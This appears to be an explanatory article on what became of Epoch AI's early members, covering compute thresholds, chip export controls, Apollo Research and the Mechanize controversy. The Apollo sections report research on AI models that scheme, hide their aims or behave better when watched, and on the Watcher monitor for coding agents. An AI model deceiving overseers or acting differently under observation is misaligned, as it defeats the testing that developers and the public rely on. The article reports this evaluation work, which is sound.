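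A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A year later, by Epoch's estimate, Grok 4 had used five times that many. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they grow tenfold about every 17 months, and a threshold set at the frontier soon covers models well behind it. Falling prices also weaken the protection for small companies. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $7 million by 2030.

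Heim had another answer, from a paper on rising compute efficiency that he wrote with Pilz and Nicholas Brown. Efficiency gains let more groups reproduce what the leaders have already done, but as GovAI summarizes the argument, they also help the biggest spenders push further ahead. New dangers should therefore appear first in the models with the most compute, where a threshold will cover them. This is a good argument for watching the frontier, but it doesn't help once a dangerous capability takes little compute to reproduce. When Wiblin pressed him on this, Heim agreed. He said controls on compute would give society some years, after which it would have to rely on defenses, perhaps including AI systems better than those available to attackers.

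### Export controls and America's lead

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Heim told Wiblin that these controls were aimed at the chips in AI data centers, though people often thought they were about chips for tanks and rockets. He also thought the controls could support safety regulation, because a developer couldn't escape safety rules by moving abroad if the best chips went only to countries that enforced the same rules.

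The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, extended the controls worldwide. The United States and 18 close allies would face few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, would remain cut off, and most others could import a limited number of chips, or more if the buyers met security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In an analysis for RAND, Heim argued that the framework was necessary and that China could not easily supply the countries that faced limits. In mid-2026 Chinese chipmakers still couldn't match Nvidia's H200 at scale, which gives some support to his second point.

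The framework never took full effect. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rescission also removed the controls on trained parameters.

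Heim had pointed out in his work on cloud computing that a company can use chips it doesn't possess. The replacement closes that gap. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need licenses too, because the chips might be diverted.

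Heim's best-known argument about China is that America's real advantage in AI is its much larger stock of compute. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but said that comparing the best models missed this advantage. One training run uses only part of a country's chips, and the rest determine how many people and businesses can use AI and how many experiments researchers can run. Sastry and colleagues collected figures that support this. Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division had each estimated that running trained models accounted for 80% or more of AI computing, although Google's figure was 60%.

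The size of that advantage depends on how well the controls work, and American policy has wavered. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December. Smuggling may matter more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough power for about a million H100s. If the figure is right, America's lead in compute is smaller than official sales suggest, and chips have been much harder to withhold than the 2024 paper implied.

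## Where did Marius Hobbhahn and the other early members go?

Heim wanted to use training-compute thresholds to pick out the AI models that deserve closer scrutiny. Hobbhahn went on to do that kind of scrutiny at Apollo Research, a London organization he co-founded in May 2023. It tests whether models are scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 with two of its early staff to start Mechanize, a company that helps AI developers automate work. Sevilla, Ho and Roldán stayed at Epoch.

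### From forecasting to scheming

According to his CV, Marius Hobbhahn was a part-time research fellow at Epoch from June 2022 to April 2023, while he worked on a doctorate in Tübingen. His thesis was on making Bayesian machine learning, which uses probabilities to represent a model's uncertainty, faster and easier to scale.

Hobbhahn was already doing safety research on the side before he moved to Apollo, and Epoch was never his main job. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant for this research. He had also studied deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term.

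Hobbhahn told Prospect that "AI going wrong is a pretty strong motivation" shortly before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Prospect's profile, Apollo faced the difficulty that a developer who tries to train a model to be truthful may only train it to say what people want to hear. Hobbhahn planned to study both what goes on inside models and how they behave, which he compared to psychology. He named Apollo mainly after the Greek god, because of the god's association with truth and light.

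In its 2023 founding announcement, Apollo Research argued that many of the catastrophes people fear from AI involve a model that seems aligned but hides its real aims. Good ways of detecting deception would also help researchers tell whether a training method had really made a model safer, and would give lawmakers concrete failures to examine. Epoch's trend lines may help predict when more capable models will arrive, but they can't be used to tell whether a particular model is deceiving anyone.

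### What Apollo does

Apollo tests models for AI companies before release, and the companies include its results in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Hobbhahn's biography at the Foresight Institute lists six more system cards with Apollo's results, for models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, Hobbhahn names Google and Meta among the companies Apollo works with.

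Apollo has found that several leading models can scheme when strongly pushed toward a goal, and that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight.

Models that behave well only when they are watched are a problem for anyone who tests them. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made evaluations its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Its first priority is now a "science of scheming", which studies how trends in training affect models' behavior. For example, its researchers are looking at whether models become more deceptive when developers use reinforcement learning on longer tasks. This is partly a forecasting question, so Hobbhahn has returned to something like his work at Epoch.

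Apollo Research also wants to start testing models earlier. In September 2026 it argued that checking only the finished version of a model misses problems that arise during development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. In November it described a four-month pilot with OpenAI that involves six evaluators and covers training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. The plan includes public reports.

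Apollo's work for governments is mostly advisory. According to the history on its site, it made policy recommendations to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and has since worked with officials at the EU AI Office, a UN advisory body and the US Congress. Charlotte Stix, its chief governance officer, led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Her team has also written about the models that AI companies use internally, which raise their own legal questions, including how far the EU's AI Act covers them. In May 2026 Apollo said it would open a Washington office in June. By the end of September Hobbhahn had testified before the US Senate and warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

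### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo began much as Epoch did, as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, with money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy first supported Apollo in June 2023, the month after the launch. The funder's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700.

In January 2026 Apollo left its sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) said the main reason was growing demand, as AI companies wanted more safety research and testing than a nonprofit could easily supply. Apollo also expected AI safety to become a large market that it could help shape. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Philanthropy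 still pays for part of its governance work and research.

The investors' money is for products, the first of which is Watcher. It monitors coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. One part of Watcher blocks or redirects an agent that is about to break limits set by a company's security team, for example by leaking a password. Another part keeps a record so that engineers can later work out what went wrong. Apollo chose coding agents because it expects the lessons to carry over to more capable systems, and because its researchers can learn from monitoring real agents.

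Selling these tools creates a conflict of interest. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the forefront of building or using agents. It may also test some of those companies' models, so a harsh report could lose it a sale.

Apollo's main structural safeguard is a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher best known for the forecast *AI 2027*, who is also a research advisor to Epoch. He holds one of three board seats, so the other two directors can outvote him on any simple-majority vote. Apollo promises to add a second mission director if the board grows to six.

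Before the change, donors had paid for the nonprofit's work. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought it at that price. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company, and says it told its philanthropic funders the same.

### Besiroglu and Mechanize

Besiroglu's departure drew a much stronger reaction. On April 17, 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil introduced a startup meant to "enable the full automation of the economy" in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025). Barnett had already left Epoch. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, according to Dyos's Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025).

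The three had been working on the economics of automation at Epoch AI. Less than four weeks earlier, Epoch had published GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. All three are among its authors, along with Sevilla, Ho and Roldán.

The founders of Mechanize bet that most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary jobs and not from "geniuses in a data center", a dig at a phrase made popular by Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic. Workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and the founders called the potential market "absurdly large". They thought the models of the time were too unreliable to capture much of it, partly because they couldn't carry out long plans. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces in which models could learn.

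Its backers include the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, Marcus Abramovitch, and Patrick Collison, who heads the payments company Stripe. The announcement also originally named Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but the company no longer lists him.

Few startups have been as open as Mechanize about wanting to replace people. In The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that most technology executives once "had the decency to lie about it" and talked about helping workers. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI can't fill. That is reasonable for partial automation, but if Mechanize achieves its stated aim, no such roles will remain. He also said that people have income from rents, dividends and government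 welfare, but those without assets would depend on welfare.

### A betrayal?

Much of the anger came from people who worry about AI risk and had thought of Epoch as an ally. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected other reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute respected the founders' work at Epoch but expected automation on this scale to be a huge loss for most people and to speed up a runaway increase in AI capabilities. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, found it "particularly jarring" that people who had built public tests of AI were now using that work to speed up AI development. He argued that tests influence what AI companies focus on, so people who are skilled at making tests are also skilled at making models more capable.

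Besiroglu told Ngo that the three founders had never belonged to the AI safety community. Ngo accepted that this made them a less typical example of what he was criticizing, but thought they had benefited enough from the community for the criticism to apply. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, backed Besiroglu, saying the founders had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed to want AI to slow down. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He pointed out that Epoch's leaders had talked about safety online, and quoted Sevilla's statement three months earlier that "I personally take AI risks seriously."

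Besiroglu's account of why he helped start Epoch fits his reply to Ngo. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, recorded before the split, he recalled that academics were carefully studying narrow questions while the people who thought about the big picture weren't being rigorous, and he wanted to study the big picture rigorously. He didn't mention making AI safer. But Epoch's first large grant came from a program on the risks of advanced AI, and the organization looked for donors and staff among people who cared about those risks. Those people had some reason to feel let down, even if nobody had promised them anything.

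Sevilla stayed at Epoch and defended wanting AI to develop faster. He wrote on Twitter that his reasons were partly selfish, since rapid growth in ten years instead of twenty might make a big difference to his older relatives' health. He would not accept a 100-year delay to cut the chance that AI turns out badly from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk by a factor of 100.

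He also said that he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He stressed that these were his own views and that his staff held a range of others. He noted that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read predictions of very rapid progress, both relied on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with them. Coefficient Giving continued to fund Epoch.

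Mowshowitz thought the dispute was largely about timing. In an interview with Patel, who was also an investor in the company, Besiroglu and Erdil said they expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does around 2040 to 2045. Automating routine work now brings mostly ordinary benefits if superintelligence is that far away, but it leaves less time to make superintelligence safe if it is near.

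AI coding has already advanced faster than the two men's tone suggested in that interview, where they played down how good AI was at programming. In an undated guide for job applicants, written after the company had grown to about 35 people, Mechanize tells its engineers that they won't write much code themselves because "humans writing code is too slow", and that new hires' most common mistake is underestimating today's coding agents. This makes the 2040s look late for a forecast about every remote job, though it doesn't refute the forecast.

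The founders gave their critics a longer answer in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or agreed text to respond to, and used the title to claim that its predictions can't be tested. One reader objected that the founders would accept only empirical evidence. The objection has some merit, since waiting for direct evidence of a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of trying to prevent one.

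### What Mechanize sells

By May 2026, Mechanize was selling reinforcement learning environments to leading AI companies. It does not train models itself. In each environment, a model gets an office task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature to a program, and a grader scores the result. AI companies use the scores as rewards in training or to measure how good a model is. Mechanize is starting with software engineering, but its long-term goal is still to automate "all valuable work in the economy."

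One engineer usually spends about a week on each task, mostly on the grading. Automated tests are reliable, but they only work if the instructions are very specific. A second AI model can judge more open-ended work, but less consistently, so most graders combine the two. The engineer also has to show that models fail for good reasons. Mechanize wants a model to fail for making a design decision without consulting the people affected, but not for saving good work in a place the grader never checked.

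Apollo suspects that this kind of training, reinforcement learning on long tasks, may push models toward subtle deception and rule-breaking, which would mean Besiroglu's company is making Hobbhahn's job harder. Apollo is still studying whether the problem gets worse with scale.

### Who stayed at Epoch

Epoch AI's team page from March 2026 lists Sevilla as executive director, Ho as a researcher and Roldán as a software engineer. By December Sevilla's title was chief executive officer. Ben Cottier and David Owen, who joined early, were senior researchers. Villalobos wasn't on the list, so he had probably left by then, and his current job is unclear. Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jenny Xiao were missing too.

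Sevilla and Ho still study computing power, but they now spend more time on what companies do with a model after its main training run. In September 2025, they and two colleagues explained that GPT-5 had needed less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. The next month, Sevilla and Ho estimated with Jean-Stanislas Denain that OpenAI had enough chips to run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. In January 2026, they wrote with Hannah Petrovic about whether AI companies can become profitable. In May, Sevilla and Luke Emberson found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

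| Founder | Role in 2022 | Left Epoch | Latest known post (date of source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | Still there | Chief executive officer, Epoch AI (December 2026) |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director | 2025 | Co-founder, Mechanize (November 2025) |
| Pablo Villalobos | Staff researcher | Probably by March 2026 | Unknown |
| Anson Ho | Staff researcher | Still there | Researcher, Epoch AI (March 2026) |
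| Edu Roldán | Software engineer | Still there | Software engineer, Epoch AI (March 2026) |
| Lennart Heim | Strategy specialist | Year unknown | Independent adviser on chips and AI policy (May 2026) |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Research fellow, part-time | 2023 | Chief executive, Apollo Research (September 2026) |
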